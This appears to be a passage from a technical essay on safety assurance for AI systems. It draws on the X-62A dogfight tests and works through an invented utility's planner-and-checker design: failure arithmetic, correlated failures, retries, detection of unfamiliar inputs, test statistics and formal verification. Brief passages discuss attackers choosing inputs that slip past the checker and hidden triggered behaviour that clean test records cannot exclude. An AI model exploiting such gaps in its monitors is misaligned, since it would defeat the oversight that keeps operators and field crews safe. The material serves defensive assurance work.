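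The agents needed such limits. They learned to dogfight in simulators, in a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and beat a human pilot five times out of five. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that nobody had yet trained them to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. The developers added structural limits before the first real flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

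Agents from two research programmes flew the X-62A on 12 test flights in December 2022. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager said that the team had no major problems but that some results differed from the simulations. Such differences are a good reason for limits that don't depend on the simulator. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) says the safety trips let engineers change an agent in response to flight data and fly it again within hours.

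*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the DARPA team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights from December 2022 to September 2023. That September, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. It began with defensive manoeuvres to build confidence in its safety, then moved on to attacks in which the jets passed within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 mph.

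The safety pilots could disengage the AI at any time, and Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights. Neither Kohler nor Defense News gives the number of automatic trips, so these accounts do not show how often an agent came close to a limit. They are evidence that the whole arrangement was safe over 21 flights, a small number, but much weaker evidence about the agents themselves.

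In the earlier dogfights, humans had locked on to the targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* describes a campaign, ended in April 2026, in which an AI agent used live readings from an infrared sensor to find a crewed T-38 jet and steer towards it. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts over eight flights, with three months for integration and ground tests. The company built both the agent and the sensor, and its release does not mention failed attempts. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel campaign in which the school tested enhanced safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits chosen by its user.

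The school could take these risks because it tested the new controller within well-established limits. Engineers knew from long experience what an F-16 can withstand, and ordinary instruments measure most of what matters, such as speed and altitude. The aircraft usually had enough height to recover, and a trained pilot was ready to take over. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that none of these tests carried more risk than flying an F-16 normally.

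Many other projects lack at least one of these conditions. A hospital that wants a language model to suggest treatments has no list of 200 measurable limits that separates good advice from bad. The utility is somewhere in between, with long experience of switching rules and equipment ratings but no instrument that shows where its crews are standing. Even a mature envelope covers only the harms its designers considered. For example, an agent could intercept the wrong aircraft without exceeding any limit on speed or load.

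### Multiplying the two chances

A dangerous plan takes effect at the utility only if the model drafts it and the checker misses it:

P(dangerous plan carried out) = P(model drafts one) × P(checker misses it, given that the model drafted it)

The company allows 1% of the model's draft plans to be dangerous and allows the checker to miss 2.5% of those, so the allowed rate of missed dangerous plans is 0.01 × 0.025 = 0.00025, or 1 in 4,000. At 400 plans a year, this would allow 40 dangerous drafts in ten years, one of which the checker would miss. The formula assumes no reduction in risk from staff and relies on claim 4.2, that the checker never makes a sound plan dangerous.

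The 2.5% figure fits the earlier split of the limit between wrong records and the planner's own mistakes. In 8,000 plans, the planner could make 80 dangerous mistakes with correct records, and the checker would miss one of them. A wrong crew record could cause one more dangerous draft, which the checker would also miss because it reads the same record. That makes 2 misses out of 81, or just under 2.5%. Half of the misses the checker is allowed would therefore come from a kind of error it cannot detect.

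The team could reach the same combined rate with other numbers, such as 5% for the model and 0.5% for the checker. A better checker can make up for a worse model, but very low error rates are hard to demonstrate. Showing that the model drafts a dangerous plan at most 1% of the time, and that the checker misses at most 2.5% of those plans, takes far fewer tests than showing that the model alone drafts at most one dangerous plan in 4,000.

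The team also has to count the sound drafts that the checker rejects. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes measuring the safety a monitor adds, the hazard that remains, and how much the monitor reduces availability. Over ten years, the utility's checker would stop 39 dangerous plans and let one through. If it also rejected 5% of the 3,960 sound drafts, staff would have to write another 198 plans by hand, some of them during storms.

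False alarms can also lead people to remove the protection. In research for Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. Its developers therefore had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, they set the system to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

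### When both barriers fail together

Shared data can raise the second factor well above its target. Suppose one dangerous draft in ten comes from a wrong crew record. The checker misses all of those and 2.5% of the rest, so the second factor becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.025 = 0.1225. The company would then carry out a dangerous plan about once every two years, even though the checker's code has no fault.

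Shared assumptions have the same effect. If the same engineers chose the training examples and set the checker's limits, and they believed that a silent sensor means a dead line, the model and the checker could both treat a live line as dead.

Two barriers can even fail together when they share no data, because the same conditions make both of them worse. The figures below are invented, like the rest of the example:

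| Conditions | Share of drafts | Drafts that are dangerous | Chance that the checker misses a dangerous draft | Dangerous plans carried out, as a share of all plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other days | 90% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.0045% |
| Severe storms | 10% | 5.5% | 16% | 0.088% |
| Whole year | 100% | 1% | 2.5% if the company tests with one storm case in ten | 0.0925% |

Both components appear to meet their targets, but the company would carry out 3.7 times as many dangerous plans as it allows. Most dangerous drafts occur in storms, when the checker is weakest, so its true miss rate is 9.25%. The company should therefore apply both targets to storms separately.

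*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) describes how the general safety standard IEC 61508 handles dependence between components. Engineers must establish that a learned component and its monitor are sufficiently independent, checking for causes that could disable both at once and for failures that could spread from one to the other. If they succeed, they may treat the learned component as unrelated to safety, and the monitor takes on the learned component's safety requirements. The utility cannot treat its learned component this way while both components read the same crew record.

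A second copy of the checker would not help either. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents in engineering, notes that the main common-cause concern in digital control systems for nuclear plants is a software fault present in every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs, but these can still fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program, written separately from the same specification, and found that several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For the utility, a different source of data, such as a call to the nearest crew before a switch closes, would probably help more than a different program.

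Retries are a less obvious danger. It seems harmless to let the planner try again after a rejection, but each new draft is another chance for the checker to make a mistake. If it misses a dangerous draft with probability α, and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of *k* dangerous drafts is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

Wan and colleagues calculate that a checker with a 5% miss rate would pass at least one of 10 dangerous drafts 40% of the time, and at least one of 50 drafts 92% of the time. Suppose a storm leads the utility's planner to produce five dangerous drafts in a row. A checker with a 2.5% miss rate would have about a 12% chance of passing at least one. If such a run occurred on 1% of requests, the company would exceed its limit almost fivefold. Retrying doesn't always raise the risk this way, because the increase disappears if the checker makes the same decision every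 time.

Wan and colleagues propose fixing this by working out all the permitted actions before looking at any draft. The utility's checker could first list every line that may carry power, then accept only drafts that power lines on the list. If the list is right, the planner can retry any number of times without making an occupied line live. If the utility cannot produce such a list, it can limit the planner to one retry before staff take over.

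### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The model and the checker may both do worse in conditions unlike those the company tested, so it would help to know when those conditions arise. Detectors of unfamiliar inputs compare new data with the training data and raise an alert if the difference is too large. Many of them calculate a distance. Suppose *a* is the number of crews at work and *b* the number of faults, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and that the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A common formula, the Mahalanobis distance, is then

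distance = √[(a² − 2 × 0.9 × ab + b²) / (1 − 0.9²)]

A storm with many crews and many faults (*a* = 2, *b* = 2) has a distance of 2.1, while a night with many crews and few faults (*a* = 2, *b* = −2) has a distance of 8.9, although neither the number of crews nor the number of faults is unusual by itself. Perhaps most of the faults that night have gone unreported. Fixed limits on each number would miss this unusual combination, so the detector adds a useful check to the written operating conditions.

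*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews methods of this kind and distinguishes several gaps they might have to detect. For a European car's sign detector, a Chinese road sign lies outside the operating conditions. A rare European sign lies inside them, but the training data may contain too few examples. The way developers trained the model may also have kept it from learning a sign. This last gap is the hardest to find by comparing inputs with the training data, because the sign may closely resemble examples in it.

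Hodge and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained 20 detection methods on data with unreliable labels. Performance fell clearly, in ways that were hard to predict, and many of the methods could not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones that the model had misclassified. Conditions can also change slowly, so that each input can look normal while the average drifts. To catch this, engineers have to monitor groups of inputs over time as well as single inputs.

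Hodge and colleagues advise engineers to give a detector measurable targets, such as the share of unfamiliar inputs it must catch and the share of familiar ones it may flag. This is better than asking for a "robust" detector, but the utility still cannot put the resulting rate into its formula, because a detector can catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and still catch few dangerous drafts if most of those drafts come from familiar inputs. For example, when a crew moves to the next pole without updating the record, the record looks ordinary.

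The detector may also flag drafts written in the conditions for which the company bought the system. Severe storms are rare in its records, so a sensitive detector might flag 30 of the 40 severe-storm drafts in a year. The company could respond to a flag with stricter limits instead of a full stop, perhaps by requiring a radio call to every crew near the route.

### When staff count as a barrier

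Control-room staff must approve every plan, so the company could add a third factor to the formula, the share of dangerous plans they miss, once it has measured it. Until then the factor stays at 1, as if they caught none, because a person whose job is to prevent an accident may not be watching, as in the Uber crash.

The utility's staff have a harder job than the X-62A's safety pilots did, because they have to find a mistake in a plan that a computer has just approved. The X-62A's safety trips detected the danger and steadied the aircraft before handing it over, so the pilot did not have to notice a subtle error in the AI's planned actions.

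To measure how often staff catch dangerous drafts, the company could run drills that mix sound drafts with dangerous ones that pass the checker. If staff stopped 24 of 40 dangerous drafts, they would miss 40%, and the chance of carrying out a dangerous plan would fall from 0.00025 to 0.0001, or one every 25 years. Staff would probably do worse in service, because a drill in which one plan in ten is dangerous keeps them alert, while in normal work they would see such a plan about once in ten years, often late in a long night shift. A fairer drill would hide a few dangerous drafts among many ordinary ones, at the hours when storms keep staff busiest, and prevent anyone from carrying out the dangerous ones.

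The drills must also include draft plans based on wrong records. Staff who compare a plan with the same crew record the checker used add almost no protection against that error, however careful they are. If their procedure tells them to speak to each crew first, they get new information and could catch the error.

### When the fallback causes harm

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath it, and dragged her about 20 feet.

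Cruise's software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and commanded the car to move out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was, according to the recall report the company filed in November 2023 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software to keep a car stationary after a similar crash. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. A year after the recall, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false report that left out the dragging.

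Pulling over is usually a sensible fallback because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under or beside the car, and Cruise's software chose it because of a mistaken classification. A fallback needs the same hazard analysis as the normal action, including an assessment of when using it would be dangerous.

The developers of Auto GCAS, a collision avoidance system, ranked preventing collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during aerial refuelling, for example, or when equipment it relies on has failed. If it acted with a faulty navigation unit, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

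A rover on Mars can usually halt and wait for instructions, but some systems, such as an aeroplane in flight, cannot safely stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks that keep the vehicle moving, such as a circle in which an aircraft can wait or an orbit in which a spacecraft stays clear of a nearby spacecraft. These fallbacks work only for a limited time, because the aircraft will run out of fuel, and a small disturbance can push a spacecraft off its orbit unless something corrects it.

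The utility has the same difficulty, since leaving the network alone can also kill someone. It needs a different fallback for each situation:

| Situation | Fallback | How the fallback could cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| The checker rejects a draft before any switch has moved | Staff write a plan by hand | A fallen line stays live in the meantime (H-2) |
| A crew starts work on the next line when the plan is half done | Hold the network in its present state | Demand rises and overloads a transformer on a temporary route (H-3) |
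| Sensors fail when the plan is half done | Reverse the last step | A crew has begun work on the line that this makes live (H-1) |
| A hospital is close to the end of its backup power | Use a plan prepared before the storm | The plan uses a line that has since fallen (H-2) |

The company can test these in drills, which would begin to supply the storm evidence missing from claim 6. It also needs to set a deadline for giving up on the model. If a hospital's backup power lasts six hours and staff need up to two hours to write and carry out a plan by hand, staff have to start within four hours of the power failure. A one-hour margin would move the deadline to three hours, and it would apply even if the planner seems likely to produce a good draft on the next retry.

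## Working out what testing can show

The invented utility now has a limit for each barrier. The model may draft a dangerous plan at most 1% of the time, and the checker may miss at most 2.5% of those drafts. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall limit of 1 in 4,000. Claims 3 and 4 in the tree still have no evidence from storms. The company needs to know how many tests would support its numbers and what conditions those tests must meet.

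### What a run of clean tests rules out

Suppose a system fails dangerously on a share *p* of requests. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and *n* independent tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is large, a long clean run is unlikely. Engineers commonly rule out every value of *p* that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the borderline value:

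p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, an engineer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the system fails on at most about 1% of requests. The 500 clean storm replays suggested earlier for the checker would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 167, which is 24 times the company's limit.

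*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% means a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that this particular system is good, which also depends on how likely a good system was before testing.

To show directly that the system meets the limit of 0.00025, the utility would need 11,982 plans with no dangerous ones among them, which would take about 30 years at 400 plans a year. A single dangerous plan would invalidate the result, although a system exactly at the limit would produce about three in that time.

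*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the general safety standard IEC 61508. The table is based on the same arithmetic and is meant for companies that want to rely on the past record of existing software. For failure probabilities between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, the band that contains the utility's limit, the table requires 30,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence. The number is higher because it covers the strict end of the band, 1 in 10,000.

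### Testing the model and the checker separately

The company needs far fewer tests if it tests the two barriers separately, because each one has a much looser limit. It wants 95% confidence in both results together, so it allows each test a 2.5% chance of being misleading:

- For the model, 0.99ⁿ must be at most 0.025, which takes 368 clean drafts.
- For the checker, 0.975ⁿ must be at most 0.025, which takes 146 dangerous drafts, all of which it must reject.

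The chance that either test misleads the company is then at most 2.5% + 2.5% = 5%. The two tests need 514 cases in total, instead of 11,982.

The 146 dangerous drafts are hard to collect. They have to resemble the ones the model produces, because the checker may catch more of the faulty plans that engineers invent. In service, a model that just meets its limit would produce about four dangerous drafts a year, so collecting 146 would take more than 36 years. The company can instead run the planner on replayed storms. If 1% of its drafts are dangerous, about 14,600 drafts will yield enough, and a planner that makes fewer dangerous drafts will need a longer run. Someone also has to identify the dangerous drafts without using the checker's limits, because those limits would find only the drafts that the checker already rejects.

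The test of the model requires 368 drafts. The company decided to apply its targets to severe storms separately, and it drafts only 40 plans a year in such storms. Collecting 368 of them would take more than nine years, so this test needs replays too.

A planner can also meet the required rate and still fail the test. If 0.5% of its drafts are dangerous, half the permitted rate, it has only a 16% chance of producing 368 clean ones. At 0.1% the chance is 69%. The company could instead allow one dangerous draft, which raises the number of tests to 555 and gives a planner with a 0.1% rate an 89% chance of passing. It has to choose before testing begins, because a team that plans for 368 clean drafts, sees a dangerous one and then continues to 555 gives a bad planner two chances to pass.

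### How the assumptions can fail

These counts depend on several assumptions, and a team with a new task has less reason than most to take them for granted.

| Assumption | How it could fail at the utility | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The tests resemble real use | Most replays come from mild storms, because the worst ones cut off the sensors | The result applies only to mild storms |
| Each test is independent of the others | All 368 drafts come from the same three storms | The company has far fewer than 368 separate tests |
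| The system stays the same | The supplier updates the model after draft 200 | The count starts again |
| Someone notices every failure | The engineers recognise only 80% of the dangerous drafts | 368 apparently clean drafts rule out only rates above 1.25% |
| The company counts every attempt | Developers keep retraining the model until a version passes | If ten versions all have a rate of 1%, there is a 22% chance that at least one passes |

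The formula can mislead most when the tests are not independent. Suppose the replays are so alike that the planner either handles all of them or fails on all of them. A planner with a 1% failure rate would then have a 99% chance of passing all 368 tests, whereas the formula gives 2.5%. More replays of the same kind would not change this.

Salako and Zhao showed that even a small doubt about whether test results are independent can eventually undermine an assessor's confidence. In one of their examples, she thinks there is a 5% chance that the results of successive tests are positively correlated. Her confidence, calculated as cautiously as her beliefs allow, rises with the first clean tests, peaks, and then falls towards zero as the clean run continues. Nearly every real system fails now and then, so when the clean run becomes long enough, the most likely explanation is that the tests are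 too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. Their model gives no weight to the possibility that the software has no faults. According to their preliminary results, the effect is much weaker when the assessor allows for that.

Daniels and Tudor think engineers should not apply these statistics to most software. They give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. Started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. Another program has a counter that overflows on its 65,536th run, so it is certain to fail after 65,535 perfect runs.

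Both examples are good reasons to distrust a clean record, but the tests in them did not resemble later use. The examples therefore do not show that a probability of failure is meaningless. They do suggest how the utility should test its planner. If the planner keeps any information from one draft to the next, the utility should test it in the state it would be in after ten hours of a storm, and should include runs longer than any storm on record.

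Daniels and Tudor also want engineers to restart the count after any change, unless the engineers can justify keeping the earlier results. Retraining can affect everything a model does, so this exception will rarely apply to the planner.

### Where testing runs out

The utility's limit is modest compared with those in aviation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing, which is about 1.14 million years on a single test unit, or 114 years on 10,000 units running at once. A reliable estimate would require more than one failure.

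Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also looked at reliability growth models, which predict how dependable a program will be from how its failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. In one experiment, a program's probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation requirement after programmers removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

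Butler and Finelli found one exception, which is that a slow system can be tested much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time for the same requirement falls to 16 days. The utility's planner gets about one request a day, so it is close to this case. But Butler and Finelli add that somebody also has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the test. If an engineer at the utility needed 20 minutes to judge a plan, judging 11,982 plans would be possible but would take almost 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's work.

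In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, showed why finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns. They used records from the testing of a command and control system:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated average time to the next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
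| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the first row and the last, total test time grew almost twelvefold, while the time between failures grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so the faults fixed later take longer to find and matter less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

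A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how bad that fault may be. So until a corrected program has run for a long time without trouble, the evidence that it is reliable is weaker than the growth curve suggests. In some large systems, the next fix eventually becomes as likely to do harm as good. Retraining the planner carries the same risk.

Littlewood and Strigini give a simple rule for what a clean period supports. If an assessor starts with no opinion about how reliable a system is, and the system then works for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it works for a further time *t* is

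t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one year without a failure, the utility would have a 50% chance of another such year and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. The rule assumes that failures occur at a constant average rate and that conditions stay the same.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, concluded that their earlier message still held and that some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B needed a failure probability of at most 1 in 10 million. A newer reactor design required 1 in a billion.

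Cheap computing has made it practical to run millions of simulated tests, so the number of tests is no longer the weak point. If all the runs are clean, the main question is whether the simulator is realistic and whether the test oracle, the person or program that judges each result, is always right.

Littlewood and Strigini also explained that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the money available. They were correcting people who cited them for a universal limit, often 1 in 10,000, which they had never proposed. They said that if they rewrote the paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident an assessor can be in a claim. Some engineers they respected wanted to stop using probabilities for software entirely. Littlewood and Strigini replied that anyone who prefers one method of approval to another is already claiming that the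 preferred method would lead to fewer accidents.

### Adding earlier confidence to the test results

An assessor usually has some reason to trust or distrust a system before testing it. In Bayesian statistics, she expresses this as a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior for a new system. If she chooses a prior because it is convenient, it will include beliefs she doesn't hold, and these can make the result too optimistic.

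Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this. The assessor states only beliefs she can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some value. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the tests. Any more detailed belief consistent with the statement would therefore give at least as much confidence.

Suppose the utility's engineers are 80% confident that at most 1 in 1,000 storm drafts is dangerous, and can say nothing else. They want to know whether the planner meets its limit of 1%. In the least favourable prior, the 80% sits at exactly 0.001, and the other 20% sits just above 0.01, where the planner breaks its limit but is as hard as possible to catch. After *n* clean drafts, their confidence that the planner meets the limit is

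0.8 × 0.999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.2 × 0.99ⁿ)

This reaches 95% after 173 clean drafts. If the engineers had started with 50% confidence in the same statement, they would need 326 clean drafts, or 569 if they had started with 10%. The calculation assumes the tests are independent and representative, as before.

The rate in the engineers' prior statement has to be below the limit by some margin. If they could say only that they were 80% confident that the rate was at most 1%, the least favourable prior would put 80% of the probability at exactly 1% and the rest just above it. No test could distinguish these rates, so their confidence would stay at 80% after any number of clean drafts.

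### Finding a prior for a new task

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes deriving the 80% from work done before operation, such as data collection, choice of architecture, training and verification. It divides a network's error into three parts: unavoidable error because the right answer is uncertain, error from the limits of the chosen architecture, and error from imperfect training. This helps a team see which part of the error a piece of evidence addresses, though Zhao and colleagues call their mapping an initial idea.

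A developer's track record is another possible source of evidence, but a weaker one than people tend to think. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an assessor with no earlier opinion of it should expect it to succeed next time with a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a supplier whose five previous planners were all good, that is 6/7, or about 86%. The calculation applies only if the new planner is similar enough to the earlier five, and nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are. If the earlier planners worked on calm days, their record is little evidence of how the new one will perform in storms.

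For a new task, the justified prior is therefore likely to be low, so the team will need more tests. The team must also avoid counting evidence twice. If the engineers became 80% confident because the planner did well on a set of replayed storms, they can't count the same replays as independent tests.

The checker is a better candidate for a strong prior, because it is a small conventional program. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suggest that reviews and proofs of such programs mainly give confidence that the program has no dangerous faults at all. If *q* is the probability that this is true, and *f* is the chance of failure per request if it is not, then the chance of getting through *n* requests is

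q + (1 − q)(1 − f)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.9, the chance stays above 90% however large *n* becomes. Rushby and colleagues suggest this explains why airliner approval works, and they propose experiments to test the explanation. A new type of airliner makes perhaps 1,000 test flights, while its whole fleet may make a hundred million flights or more. At approval, the regulator needs confidence only in the first months of service, when few aircraft are flying. Operation without failures in those months supports confidence in the next period.

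Zhao and colleagues want developers of safety-critical networks to aim for the same kind of perfection. A substantial *q* would be hard to justify for a planner that works from incomplete reports during a storm. Even for the checker, *q* covers only faults in its code, not errors in the crew record.

### Why the numbers fail against attackers and after changes

All these calculations assume that inputs are random, but an attacker chooses them. The reading model's form at the utility can be filled in 19,200 ways. Suppose that during a particular storm, exactly one of them would cause a dangerous plan to be carried out. If outsiders filled in the form at random, this would happen on average once in 19,200 notes, which is well within the limit, and 368 random test notes would have only a 2% chance of including the bad one. An attacker who finds it can send it every time, which raises the failure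 probability to 1.

Testing with attacks instead of random notes doesn't help. If a team of hired attackers fails 146 times, the company learns only that those people failed with those methods in the time they had. The next attacker is not a random draw from the same group and may have read about a new technique. A clean record also doesn't rule out hidden behaviour, since the software may work normally for years before something triggers it, as Daniels and Tudor note.

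The company therefore cannot support claim 5 with a failure rate. It needs evidence that doesn't depend on how often an input occurs, such as its access rules or a test of every possible form.

Distribution shift causes a milder form of the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, and Zhao and colleagues still list changes in use as a major challenge. But if the team knows how the mix of inputs might change, it can calculate a limit on the failure rate. If no situation becomes more than *k* times as common as it was in the tests, the failure rate can rise at most *k* times. A planner with a failure rate of 1% could reach 3% if storms with many crews became three times as common.

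This gives no protection against situations that never occurred in the tests. If customers install batteries that keep a line live after the company has disconnected it, and none of the replays included such batteries, *k* has no upper limit. The earlier results remain true only of the network without such batteries, so the company has to test again.

### What simulation, stress tests and fault injection add

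The utility can use a simulator to produce 11,982 storm plans without waiting 30 years. How useful they are depends on what the simulator leaves out. It can probably calculate currents well, because the physics is familiar and engineers can compare the results with recorded storms. It will be much worse at predicting when an exhausted crew moves to the next pole without telling anyone.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 real plans involves a situation the simulator cannot produce, and the system might fail in all of those plans. Even after 11,982 simulated plans without a failure, the company could only claim a failure rate below about 0.00025 + 0.001 = 0.00125, five times its limit. Another million simulated plans without a failure would still leave this bound above 0.001. Comparing the simulator with old storm logs and asking crews what it gets wrong would help more.

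Stress tests use conditions harsher than the system should ever meet. They work well for a bridge, because one that carries twice the normal load will also carry the normal load. This reasoning doesn't hold for software because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, software fails on particular combinations of events. A planner that copes with 60 crews might still fail with 12 crews and one misspelled street name. They regard stress testing as a way to find faults, not to measure reliability.

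Testing that over-represents some kinds of case is still useful to a team that doesn't yet know how its system fails. The team only has to keep the results separate from its count of representative tests, or weight each kind of case by how often it occurs. Suppose the company tests 200 severe-storm drafts and finds 4 dangerous ones, then tests 200 calm-day drafts and finds none. The simple average is 1%. Since one draft in ten is a storm draft in service, the weighted estimate is 0.2% overall, while the estimate for storms alone is 2%.

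In fault injection, engineers introduce a fault on purpose and watch how the rest of the system responds. The utility could disable a fifth of the sensors, delay a message or stop the planner halfway through a draft, and see whether the checker and the fallback do what the design requires. These tests show what happens after a fault occurs, but not how often it will occur. Sometimes one test is enough to show that the design has to change, for example if the checker still passes plans after losing its connection to the crew record.

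### What formal verification can prove

A test covers one input. In formal verification, a program tries to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in a stated region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which the program searches the region for a counterexample. The proof succeeds if the program can show that none exists.

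Most verifiers work with ranges instead of single values. For example, a small network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer calculates x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the second layer adds the two results. The output is always 2x₁, so it never exceeds 2. A simple verifier tracks only the range of each first-layer result, which is −2 to 2, so it calculates an upper bound of 4 for the output. If the engineer wants a proof that the output never exceeds 3, this verifier's result is inconclusive.

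The engineer can use a method that keeps track of how the values depend on each other, which finds the exact limit of 2. Or the verifier can split the problem into negative and positive values of x₂. The simple method then finds a limit of 3 in both halves, which completes the proof. A verifier that keeps splitting until it reaches a definite answer is called complete. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the verifier may run out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that graphics processor memory is also a constraint. By dividing the stored weights between two processors, they obtained a complete proof for an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers. The classifier came from a set of test problems whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

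Researchers compare their verifiers in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list the problems set that year, which included these:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a stated range of five inputs |
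| Prediction of power flows | 4,000 to 680,000 | The predicted solution stays close to the physical limits of the grid when loads vary |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence does not change its label |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels do not change the label |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one pixel and all of them do not change the label |

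Researchers set these verification problems, and a tool may run out of time on any of them. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty, since proving something about a single input pixel of a large network can be easier than proving it about all the input pixels of a small one. Most of the image properties concern only pointwise robustness around known images.

The transformers are the most relevant to language models, which use the same basic design. They have only two or three layers, because they were shrunk to make verification feasible, and they label about 60% of their pictures correctly. A language model with a billion parameters is more than 10,000 times as large. For the sentence classifier, the proof covers only the small network that takes a list of numbers as input, not the language model that turns each sentence into that list.

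Even a successful proof applies only to a mathematical description of the network. Verifiers often assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues report that the details of the calculation can change a borderline case from safe to unsafe. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests tools that examine the program code, including the rounding. The tools solved fewer than 10% of the problems that involved whole networks. Verifiers can also contain faults. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and it includes problems with known answers to expose faulty tools.

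A proof also needs a specification, and *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) points out that someone who could write a complete one would probably not need a neural network. The power-flow problems use a partial specification, which defines the grid's limits but not the best solution. These problems are also the closest to the utility's work, although the load changes in them do not exactly follow the laws of physics.

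The planner is probably too large for any of these tools. The company would get more from applying older methods of proof to the checker, which is conventional software with ten fixed limits. It could try to prove that, for every possible plan and crew record, the checker never passes a plan that makes a line live while the record lists a crew on it. Such a proof would support claim 4.2 more strongly than any number of tests. The company would still need the 146 dangerous drafts, because they test whether the ten limits cover the mistakes the model makes.

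## Moving from the first trial to regular use

Suppose the invented utility's planner produces its 368 clean storm drafts, the checker rejects all 146 dangerous ones, and engineers prove that the checker's code is correct. All this evidence still comes from recorded or simulated storms. Nobody has watched the system work on live data, or seen how a tired engineer treats a draft that looks convincing. The company can find out by increasing the system's influence gradually, after deciding what would make the company take that influence away.

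### Five stages

| Stage | What must be true to enter | Evidence it yields | What sends the system back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | The company has written down its operating conditions, hazards and limits, and engineers agree on which drafts are dangerous | How the planner and checker handle recorded storms and injected faults | More dangerous drafts than the test plan allows |
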